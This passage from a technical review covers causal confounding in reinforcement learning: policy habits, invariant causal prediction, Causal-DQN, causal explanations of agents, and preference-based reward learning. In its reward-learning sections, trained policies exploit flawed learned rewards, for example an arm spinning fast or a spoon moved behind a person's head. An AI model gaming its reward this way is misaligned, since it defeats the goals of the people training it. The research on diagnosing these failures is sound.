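In policy confounding, the agent's own habits create the misleading correlation, as with the robot that always fetches the key before it goes to the door, whereas in CoinRun the designers put it into the levels. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) formally define policy confounding as a difference between the reward or next state that the agent expects, on its usual path, from the features it attends to and what would follow if someone placed it in a situation with those features.

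In one maze used by Suau and colleagues, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour. Once it always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can choose the goal from its position alone and no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent onto the other path, PPO agents went to the wrong goal. Their performance on the icy maze improved early in training, then fell as they settled into a fixed route for each signal.

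DQN, which learns action values from a store of past experience, did not have this problem when the store held 100,000 steps, because those steps included many older routes. With a store of only 10,000 steps, it failed too, unless it kept taking a random action 10% of the time. Random actions also prevented the problem in PPO in this maze, but not in a maze where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

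In *Breaking Habits*, a follow-up on the same mazes, Suau (2025) calculated how strong the key-and-door correlation becomes. An agent that moves at random already has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the cell next to the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key there 99.9% of the time, so it almost never sees what happens when it arrives without the key.

Suau's partial remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, as many algorithms already do. In that cell, moving towards the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the baseline depends only on the agent's position, subtracting it turns these values into +0.006 and −0.994 for the more practised agent. The frequent successes then barely change the policy, while a rare failure changes it a lot. Agents trained this way did well in the altered versions of all three mazes, while agents trained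 on the raw values did badly. Rescaling the baseline-subtracted values within each batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusions about larger problems.

### Comparing several environments

If a misleading correlation differs between environments, a learner can use the difference to find the causes of an outcome. Invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests every set of candidate causes and accepts those that predict the outcome in the same way and equally well in every environment.

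Suppose the corridor robot has tried to open locks in two buildings. With the light on, it succeeded in 50% of its attempts in one building and 20% in the other, so the method rejects the light. At the door with the key, it succeeded in 60% of its attempts in both buildings, so the method accepts position and key as a pair. Adding the light to this pair doesn't change the success rates, so the method accepts the larger set too. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every accepted set, which are position and key, provided that it accepts neither without the other. In 2020, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning and proved that, for certain classes of environment, their method finds the causes of the return with high probability.

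The method assumes that the robot records all the relevant causes and that the locks work the same way in both buildings. The buildings must also differ in the right ways. If the schedules and the robot's habits were the same in both, even the empty set would pass, and the method would identify no causes. Similarly, CoinRun's 100,000 levels had different obstacles, but the coin was always next to the end wall.

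The right variation in training levels can also help ordinary training, without any explicit test for causes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. It still relied partly on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

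### Learning from logs with hidden causes

Varying the environment is often impossible when the data come from somebody else's decisions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for such data, Causal-DQN, that prepares for the worst case the data allow. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it learns a lower bound on the best achievable return:

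$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big) + P(\text{not } a \mid s)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

The first part covers the moments when the demonstrator chose $a$, and uses the average reward $\tilde R$ and next-state probabilities $\tilde P$ from the data. The second part covers the moments when the demonstrator chose another action. The data do not show what would have happened if the demonstrator had chosen $a$ then, so the method assumes the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, and the worst possible next state.

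For example, the operators who could feel whether the lock was free chose *unlock* 60% of the times they stood at the door with the key, and it always worked. If we count a success as 1 and ignore later steps, the lower bound is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is exactly the true success rate. If they had turned the key only half of the times the lock was free, the bound would be 0.3, which is too low but still a safer estimate than the 100% success rate in the logs.

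Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the data than they were.

After a million steps, Causal-DQN averaged 104% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random play is 0%, and it beat the demonstrator in seven games. Two ordinary DQN versions that learned from the same demonstrator reached 9% and 10%, and a third that played the masked games itself reached 13%. The third usually began to improve after three million steps, so Causal-DQN needed roughly a third as many steps. The results come from five runs per game.

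These results are impressive, but they do not isolate the effect of correcting for hidden causes. Ordinary DQN often overestimates actions that are rare in its data, even when nothing is hidden. Causal-DQN's pessimism about such actions would also reduce this error, and the main comparison includes no other pessimistic method for learning from recorded data. The theory also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step, whereas a hidden opponent in Pong stays near its last position. Causal-DQN also kept collecting new transitions from the demonstrator during training, which a hospital with a fixed archive could not provide.

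The bound can become very loose in long tasks. Suppose success requires 20 correct actions, the demonstrator takes each with probability 0.9, and the worst state is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the bound at the start is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the final reward, even if the correct actions always succeed. The method can still choose well despite the loose bound if it ranks the actions correctly.

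### What a robust agent must know

All these remedies aim to give an agent causal knowledge so that it can cope with change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, conversely, an agent that copes with enough changes must already have learned an approximate causal model.

They consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility. The environment contains a finite set of variables, including all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all. The best decision must depend on how these variables are distributed, and the decision must not affect any variable that influences the utility. The agent is told how the environment has changed and must choose well without retraining. The changes include fixing a variable, shifting or relabelling its values, and random mixtures of these interventions.

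If the agent's decisions are optimal under all these changes, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments, with only finely tuned exceptions. If the agent has some regret, the model recovered from its decisions is approximate. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and its graph may omit arrows for weak causal effects.

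The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a guard has to decide whether to take a torch into the corridor, and scores 1 for taking it when the corridor is dark or leaving it when the corridor is lit, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the light is on when someone sets the building's schedule to working hours. An experimenter tells the guard that this will happen with probability $q$, and that otherwise someone will switch off the light. Leaving the torch beats taking it by

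$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1,$$

so an optimal guard switches at $q = 1/(2p)$. If the guard starts to leave the torch behind at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. The experimenter repeats this with the schedule set to night, this time switching the light on in the remaining cases. If the light turns out to be on 10% of the time at night, the schedule must affect the light.

With a permitted regret of 0.05, the guard could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the experimenter could only conclude that $p$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt ran this kind of reconstruction in 1,000 small random environments and found that the errors grew with the regret.

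The theorem does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, where actions change the states that produce later rewards, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems. In 2025 they and two colleagues proved a related theorem in *General Agents Need World Models*. It shows that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy.

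### Supplied and learned causal knowledge

The theorem gives some support for building causal structure into agents, since no agent can be robust in this strong sense without causal knowledge. But it doesn't require the agent to acquire that knowledge in any particular way. General training across many environments might produce it without anyone specifying a causal graph. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

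The agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from its decisions. The agent need not contain anything resembling a graph or use one to reason. The theorem also requires good decisions under every mixture of interventions on every variable, far more than any ordinary test covers. An agent that handles a few dozen changes may know only fragments of the causal structure.

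Richens and Everitt acknowledge that general training cannot produce causal knowledge that the training data do not determine. An agent that has seen only a correlation between two variables cannot adapt reliably when one of them changes. CoinRun agents had the same problem until the designers moved some of the coins.

The value of supplying causal knowledge therefore depends largely on how freely people can vary the environment. In a simulator, moving a coin in 2% of levels is easier than specifying a causal graph, although the designer still has to suspect that the coin's position matters. In medicine, doctors cannot assign treatments freely just to create variety, so explicit assumptions about hidden causes are harder to replace.

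The theorem does not establish how many steps or human judgements the learning takes. It also assumes the utility is known, so it does not cover an agent that must learn from people what to value.

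## Whether causal structure makes agents easier to understand

Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an observer could in principle work out an agent's causal model from its decisions. Most research on explaining agents instead gives the observer a causal graph and uses it to explain what the agent did.

For that to work, a person has to be able to read the graph, the graph has to describe the environment correctly, and it has to show what the policy uses to choose an action. The corridor robot's table of arrows meets the first two conditions, since anyone can read it and the key does affect the lock. But suppose the robot has always fetched the key first, and its policy network has learned to choose *unlock* whenever it is at the locked door. An engineer with the graph would say that the robot chose *unlock* because it had the key, which is wrong about the robot even though the lock does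 need the key. Studying the lock would not reveal the mistake, but taking the key out of the robot's gripper would. This robot would keep trying to unlock the door, whereas one whose choice depended on having the key would go back to the shelf.

### Answering "why" and "why not"

Much of the later work builds on the action-influence model, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. In this structural causal model, every arrow belongs to an action, and each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. A person draws the arrows. While the agent trains, a program uses regression to fit the equations to the agent's recorded experience.

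To answer "Why did you take the key?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. Taking the key lets the robot pick up the parcel and open the door, and both lead to a delivery. In a longer chain, the program keeps only the first and last links to avoid overwhelming the user.

For a "why not" question, the program also traces the chain for the action the user had in mind. It estimates the conditions under which that action would have been the best choice, and mentions only those that differ from the actual situation. In one example from the strategy game StarCraft II, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that a barracks would be the best choice if it had three. The program answers that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

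Neither procedure examines the policy network, so an agent that built depots at random would get the same "why" explanation as an agent with a plan. Madumal and colleagues did check whether the model could predict the agent's next action. Its best accuracy was 94.7% in a simplified StarCraft II with four actions, 86.0% for balancing a pole, and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model could not handle well. They did not report the accuracy of always guessing the most common action.

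### A study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. One group only watched videos of the agent playing StarCraft II. Another also got explanations that named a relevant variable, such as "this action is likely to increase P". A third got the causal explanations with the matching part of the graph, and a fourth got a more detailed version that included the agent's low-level actions.

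After five training clips, the participants watched eight new ones and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |

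Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. The causal explanations added 2.4 points, equivalent to changing about one prediction in eight from wrong to correct. They also helped more than the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

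On five-point scales, people rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Ratings of how well people understood did not differ significantly. The causal explanations rated significantly higher than video alone only for sufficient detail. None of the four measures of trust differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to develop trust, or that the agent is "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

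The better predictions are evidence that the explanations helped, but participants may have learned about the game rather than the agent. Someone who learns what depots are for will better predict any sensible player. A stricter test would measure whether explanations lead people to expect an agent's known bad habit, such as the robot ignoring its key.

### Explanations from learned graphs

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Its method finds the graph's arrows with statistical tests like those in CDL, then trains networks to estimate how strongly each variable matters under each action. To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps and highlights every path from the action to the reward.

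In a small environment whose true dependencies were known, the method recovered 99.3% of them. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and using the networks' weights without a causal graph recovered 90.0%. This shows that the graph can describe an environment correctly. For the explanations themselves, Yu and colleagues offer only example pictures from a lunar landing game and a StarCraft II task.

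The StarCraft graph has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent having built too few workers for the data to show their effect. In the landing game, the method found no causes for whether the lander comes to rest, and they conclude that resting is not important to the policy. That doesn't follow, because a variable can matter to a policy even if the recorded data don't show what causes it.

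They also argue that their explanations are more faithful because the same model trains the agent and explains it. But the model only supplies simulated experience to a separate policy network, which could still learn to ignore the key.

The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues has a similar gap. They report that their own method, ExplainableSCM, gives 82% more stable explanations and predicts the environment almost perfectly. An explanation of the robot that ignores the key could do well on both measures and still be wrong about the robot.

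### Checking a graph against the agent's behaviour

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, build graphs from a trained agent's behavior. They object that action-influence models are uninformative in strategy games, where an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base only shows something obvious. Their graphs connect quantities that experts consider strategic, such as the number of each type of unit. For every pair of variables, the method estimates how one affects the change in the other while holding the rest constant. It keeps an arrow only if nearly all the estimates have the same sign.

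Zhang and colleagues describe such a graph as a stand-in for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not as a record of the network's internal reasoning. They tested it by predicting the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action. In a small strategy game, the predictions were 86.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree that could use every variable. In a pole-balancing task, the tree was more accurate, at 94.1% against 91.4%. The test covered only moments when the graph showed some cause for the action.

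Accurate predictions on recorded behaviour don't prove the graph has the right causes. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the dashboard light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so a graph with an arrow from the light to the brake would pass this test. Exposing the error requires an intervention, such as covering the light while someone drives.

Eight experienced players also tried CausalXRL. They predicted what would happen next in a game, sometimes with the causal graph for that moment and sometimes with SHAP values, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a network's output. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values. If all 16 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The conditions also differed in that players could look back at earlier moments only when they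 didn't have the graph. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

A graph can be hard to read even when its variables have familiar names. One of the players was puzzled by two arrows showing that heavy units reduced ranged units and vice versa. The experimenter had to explain that the arrows meant a trade-off in what to produce, not a contradiction.

### What would have changed the agent's mind

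According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some counterfactual explanations describe how the state or goal would have to differ for the agent to choose another action, while others identify actions that would have led to a better result.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) takes the second approach. Given a recorded episode, its algorithm searches for the best alternative that differs in at most $k$ actions. For yesterday's failed delivery, it would identify the wasted second step. This shows where the attempt went wrong, but not why the robot chose *deliver* at the shelf.

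In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) try to explain an agent's choice itself. They train a world model to run backwards. The model takes the action a user expected and its result, and generates a picture of the situation that would have come before. The user can compare this picture with what the agent actually faced.

In a test of the pictures, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a two-dimensional game whose ingredients include lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. The first group also reported more satisfaction and trust and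 less mental effort, and took about as long as the second.

The effect is large, but the test was unusually favourable. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, so the generated pictures largely showed that kitchen before anyone changed it. Participants could find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much.

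Such a picture can also include things that don't affect the policy's actions. If the corridor light was on in every training episode, the picture of the robot about to unlock the door will show the light on, whether or not the light affects what the robot does. To find out whether it does, the user would have to switch the light off and watch the robot.

Singh and colleagues hope that people will use the pictures to correct an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. The StarCraft and CausalXRL studies did not have people correct an agent either, so their results don't show whether explanations reduce the feedback an agent needs. The environments are also simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in settings such as grid worlds and Atari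 games.

### Explaining the reward

Some methods explain what earns a reward rather than why the agent acted. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Du and colleagues, divides a delayed reward among earlier steps and presents the redistributed rewards as an explanation of which steps mattered. The evidence is a set of plots for Ant, a simulated walking robot. In the examples shown, the redistributed rewards closely follow the simulator's true rewards. Of the 111 numbers in the robot's state, 84 are unused, and the learned causal graph leaves out most of these, though it contains some superfluous arrows. The study did not have people try to use the rewards or the graph as an explanation.

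The method guarantees that the policy cannot depend on variables that the graph doesn't connect to the reward, because the policy never receives them. When the researchers added noise to those variables, the robot walked as well as before, while the competing methods got worse. The method doesn't guarantee that the policy uses every variable it does receive. The corridor robot cannot be influenced by the light once the light is removed from its input, but it may still not check for the key, even though the key remains in the input.

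When the reward comes from a learned model, a person may want to know which behaviour the model scores highly. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user two short sequences of behaviour that start from the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car that drives straight scores 4 and one that swerves scores 2, the user may suspect that the model penalises swerving. An algorithm searches for informative pairs, such as two similar sequences with very different rewards.

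Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a neural network that stood in for a person. It learned from 800 pairs in a game about rescuing people from a fire, then predicted the rewards for new sequences. Its predictions correlated with the reward model's true outputs at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for little more than a third of the variation. The network learned much less from randomly generated pairs. A person might learn more or less than the network, especially since it received 46 handmade features of each sequence.

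The two sequences in a pair also differ only because the agent acts differently. The corridor robot cannot operate the light, so no single pair would show the same delivery with the light on and with it off. A reward model could therefore favour the light without anyone noticing.

### Variables without names

The explanations that people found useful in these studies all relied on things they already recognised. Madumal and colleagues' agent had nine state variables with names such as "supply depots". Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft variables to six by hand, and experts chose the variables for CausalXRL. Zhang and colleagues note that programs can discover concepts, but that people still have to group, prune and align them before the concepts make sense.

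A robot that learns its variables from camera images need not learn the ones people use. Suppose it needs to represent whether it holds the key and whether the light is on. It could use one variable for "holds the key" and another for "the key and the light agree", which is true when the robot holds the key and the light is on, or when neither is the case. This pair contains the same information as the original, and the robot could predict the world equally well with it. But the second variable now has arrows from working hours, the robot's position, its action and the key. All these arrows are correct, yet an engineer who saw them leading to "variable 7" would learn almost nothing. An agent that learns its variables from text could have the same problem.

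Engineers can try to name a learned variable by looking at situations in which it changes, but the name may be wrong. If the key and the parcel always moved together in the training videos, an engineer might label their shared variable "key". Someone reading the graph would then wrongly expect that variable to stay the same when the parcel is removed. The published graph for Ant is not as easy to read, because it identifies the state variables only by number.

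Naming the variables does not help much once a graph is large enough. Zhang and colleagues say that displaying hundreds of variables remains difficult, and even for CDL's small simulated table, the true causal graph has more than a hundred arrows.

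## How reward learning from few human preferences picks the wrong causes

In most of the experiments so far, a program supplied the reward. When people supply it by comparing recordings, the learner also has to work out which features of the recordings caused their choices. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually follows these steps:

1. An agent, often only partly trained, produces recordings of its behaviour.
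2. A person watches two of them and chooses the better one.
3. A program fits a reward model to the choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The model is typically a neural network that scores every step, and a recording's score is the total.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, using the model's scores as the reward.
5. In some versions, the new policy produces more recordings for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

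A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and often less. If the model can already predict the choice with 90% confidence, observing it provides at most 0.47 bits on average.

### Size or colour

Suppose the corridor robot has to pick one of two boxes, and its owners want the larger one. In every pair they compare, the larger box is red and the smaller one is blue. The reward model adds $w_{size}$ to a box's score if it is the larger and $w_{colour}$ if it is red, so the probability that the owners choose the larger box is

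$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{size} + w_{colour})}}.$$

If they choose it in $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the likelihood of the data is $P^k(1-P)^{n-k}$, which depends on the two weights only through their sum. With 90 choices out of 100, the likelihood is highest when the sum is ln 9, or about 2.2. Weights of 2.2 for size and 0 for colour give this sum, but so do 0 and 2.2, or 5.2 and −3. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not determine the individual weights.

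If the larger box is blue and the smaller one red, the difference in score becomes $w_{size} - w_{colour}$. The size explanation predicts that the owners will choose the larger box 90% of the time, and the colour explanation predicts 10%. If they choose the larger box in three such comparisons, the odds of the size explanation over the colour explanation increase by a factor of 9³ = 729. But if the colours were swapped only by chance, in one pair out of a hundred, the owners would have to answer about 300 questions to make three such comparisons.

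When the data don't separate the weights, other parts of the training determine them. Many programs penalise the sum of the squared weights, which would give size and colour weights of 1.1 each. If the software recorded colour on a scale from 0 to 10, colour would account for 99% of the difference in score under the same penalty.

A neural network's random starting weights can also affect whether it learns the intended goal or a coincidence. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid worlds with misleading coincidences. In one, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys in the training data are yellow. In others, it carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops, so calm water predicts that it has reached the goal. The reward model learned the intended goal in some runs and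 the coincidence in others. In a task with lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. With the same number of answers, better-chosen comparisons gave the highest average return in five of the six tasks, though the statistical support was weak.

### Accurate reward models and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how well preference learning works when comparisons are plentiful. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model predicts new preferences accurately but produces a policy that scores poorly on the true reward. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead of people. The recordings it compared came from expert policies that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the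 time.

In Reacher, a simulated arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
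| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning step. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the failed policy a total of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failed policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. High joint speeds had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the model gave speed a small positive weight, and the fast spinning made its effect large. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, and the scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

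Most of the 52,326 comparisons are redundant. They cover every pair of 324 recordings, and since the labels were error-free, they amount to a single ranking. Inserting the recordings into a sorted list one at a time could produce the same ranking with about 2,400 comparisons.

Tien and colleagues also tried 780 comparisons, covering every pair of 40 recordings. The larger set raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Their conclusion that the learned rewards fail regardless of the amount of data therefore fits Reacher and Itch Scratching better than Feeding. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose reward depends mostly on forward speed, the reward model no longer scored the worse policy higher when trained on 7,140 or more comparisons.

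### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs, including the joint speeds, do not affect the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policies, and performance fell almost steadily as more of them were left in. A correct list of the reward's causes would therefore have helped here.

It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input is a cause of the reward. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to reward a lower *signed* difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth. A causal graph would correctly include an arrow from the spoon's position to the reward, but it would not show that the reward should fall again as the spoon moves behind the head.

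Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model failed to learn this combination even with perfect labels, every cause visible and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating a successful scratch.

In one test, a few labelling errors also made the policies much worse, although accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. The labels came from a simulated person who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. A larger set of these noisy comparisons seemed to give worse results than a smaller one. This is surprising because the formula allows for this kind of noise, and its effects should average out.

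Tien and colleagues then hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results vary considerably between set-ups.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot failed because the reward model could not learn the task without that information.

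### How training leaves the data behind

Suppose the true reward for feeding is minus the distance from spoon to mouth in centimetres, and every recording shows the spoon in front of the face. A model whose reward is minus the signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth, predicts every comparison correctly. With the spoon at the mouth, both rewards are 0. With the spoon behind the head, 20 cm from the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

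Testing on similar recordings would never reveal this error, but a policy trained to maximise the learned reward would exploit it. Test accuracy weights errors by how often they appear in the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards any reachable situation where the predicted reward is too high. Tien and colleagues' recordings did include some states behind the head, but too few to prevent the error.

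They measured this drift by training a classifier to distinguish the recordings from the new policy's behaviour. They estimated the difference at 4.7 when the reward model's input included information about the food and 45.7 when it did not. In another test, a larger reward network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recordings, but less closely in the states that the trained policy visited.

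Tien and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both failed. First, they penalised the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, but the policy exploited the penalty too and did even worse. They also repeated the cycle 50 times, each time comparing ten new recordings with one another and with all the original ones. This added more than 22,000 comparisons even with the smallest starting set, but the policies remained poor. They describe this second test as preliminary, and it doesn't rule out better ways to choose the new comparisons.

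A reward model that works for one policy may also fail for the next. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a reward model by the agent trained alongside it, and show that the same model can fail when it is used to train a new policy from scratch. During joint training, people correct the model only in the states the first policy visits.

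### Predicting a choice that nobody has made

A reward model has to predict which recording a person would choose if shown a new pair. Showing them the pair is an intervention, and causal inference has standard conditions under which its result can be predicted from past choices.

Consistency requires that the recorded choice be the one the person would really make when shown that pair. It can fail if the person misunderstands the question or has since changed their mind. In addition, no hidden factor must influence both which pair a person sees and which option they choose. Overlap requires that every kind of pair the model will have to judge has some chance of appearing in the data.

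No dataset can satisfy the overlap condition literally. The corridor has 1,024 states, so even single snapshots of it form 523,776 different pairs. A learner therefore has to assume that choices depend on a few features and that the data cover the relevant combinations of those features. The comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones violate the second assumption. With images or text, nobody has a complete list of the features, so it is hard to check whether the data cover them.

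Data that covers ordinary behaviour isn't enough either, because the trained policy may behave in other ways. The feeding data needed more recordings of a spoon behind the head, but few people would think to include those before seeing a robot put the spoon there.

### When the same people ask and judge

Chatbot users often both write the questions and judge the answers. Their preferences can then influence both the questions and the judgments, which makes those preferences a confounder, as PabloAMC suggested in his comment on the 2021 proposal.

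Imagine a hospital chatbot with equal numbers of questions from doctors and patients. Doctors prefer the more technical of two answers 90% of the time, whatever the subject, and patients 20% of the time. Doctors write 80% of the questions about doses, and patients write 80% of those about symptoms. The share of technical answers among the preferred ones is then

- for doses, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%
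- for symptoms, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

A reward model given only the questions and answers will learn to favor technical answers to questions about doses, even though the subject of a question has no effect on which answer anyone prefers. A patient who asks about a dose will then get a technical answer, which patients reject four times out of five.

If the hospital assigned questions to judges at random, technical answers would win 55% of the time on both subjects. This would remove the false effect of the subject, but the average would not describe either group's preference well. Recording who made each choice would let the model learn both preferences, as long as doctors sometimes ask about symptoms and patients sometimes ask about doses. If each group asked about only one subject, the model could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the group.

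### Too few labels or the wrong labels

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the error that appears in a new setting into two parts. Estimation error comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as more are collected. Shift error comes from relying on correlations that no longer hold, so more comparisons from the original setting do not remove it. The analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model towards the preferred answers without using a separate reward model.

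An irrelevant feature can gain weight if the preferred answers contain more of it on average, or if it correlates with a real cause and takes some of that cause's weight. Moya and colleagues prove, using an approximation for small differences in score, that either condition "generically" leaves the feature with some weight even with unlimited data.

The boxes show an important exception. Suppose the colours are swapped in one comparison out of ten, and the owners choose the larger box 90% of the time whatever its colour. The chosen box is red in 82% of comparisons, and size and colour have a correlation of 0.8, so both conditions hold. In Moya and colleagues' approximation, with the scaling constant set to 1, the weights have to satisfy

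$$w_{size} + 0.8\,w_{colour} = 1.6, \qquad 0.8\,w_{size} + w_{colour} = 1.28.$$

The solution is 1.6 for size and exactly 0 for colour, because the two effects cancel. The solution for colour is 0 whenever the model includes everything the person cares about, has the right mathematical form, and learns from data in which the correlation sometimes fails to hold. Under these conditions, mistakes about colour come from having too few labels, although correcting them may take very many labels if swapped colours are rare.

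The error becomes permanent if the colours are never swapped or if a cause is hidden. Suppose the owners also prefer heavier boxes, the robot doesn't record weight, and red boxes tend to be heavier. Colour then helps to predict the owners' choices, so the learned reward still depends on colour however many choices they make. More labels of the same kind also cannot supply the missing information about the hidden food in Feeding or the unrecorded professions in the hospital. The scratching reward is different because the model had the information and still didn't find the rule.

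Moya and colleagues address this problem by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, with the winner picked at random. For the robot, a tie would be a red box and a blue box of the same size. Random choices between them push the colour weight towards zero and leave the size weight largely unchanged. In a test with invented hotels, a language model trained by DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time when the irrelevant details followed their usual pattern, but 64% when the pattern was reversed. Adding ties raised accuracy on the reversed pattern to 87% without reducing it on the usual one.

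The choice of ties matters too. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar hotel test and selected the ties whose two answers the trained model scored most differently. With the pattern reversed, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. A program created the ties by copying seven irrelevant details from one hotel to another, so people didn't have to judge the new pairs, though someone still had to know which details were irrelevant. People can also provide such knowledge by giving a reason with each choice, as in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026).

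## Adding reasons, features and better-chosen questions to preference data

When the robot's owners choose a large red box over a small blue one, they usually know which difference mattered to them, but a click doesn't record it. They could also name the deciding feature, compare the boxes one feature at a time, or give a reason in their own words.

### Asking which feature mattered

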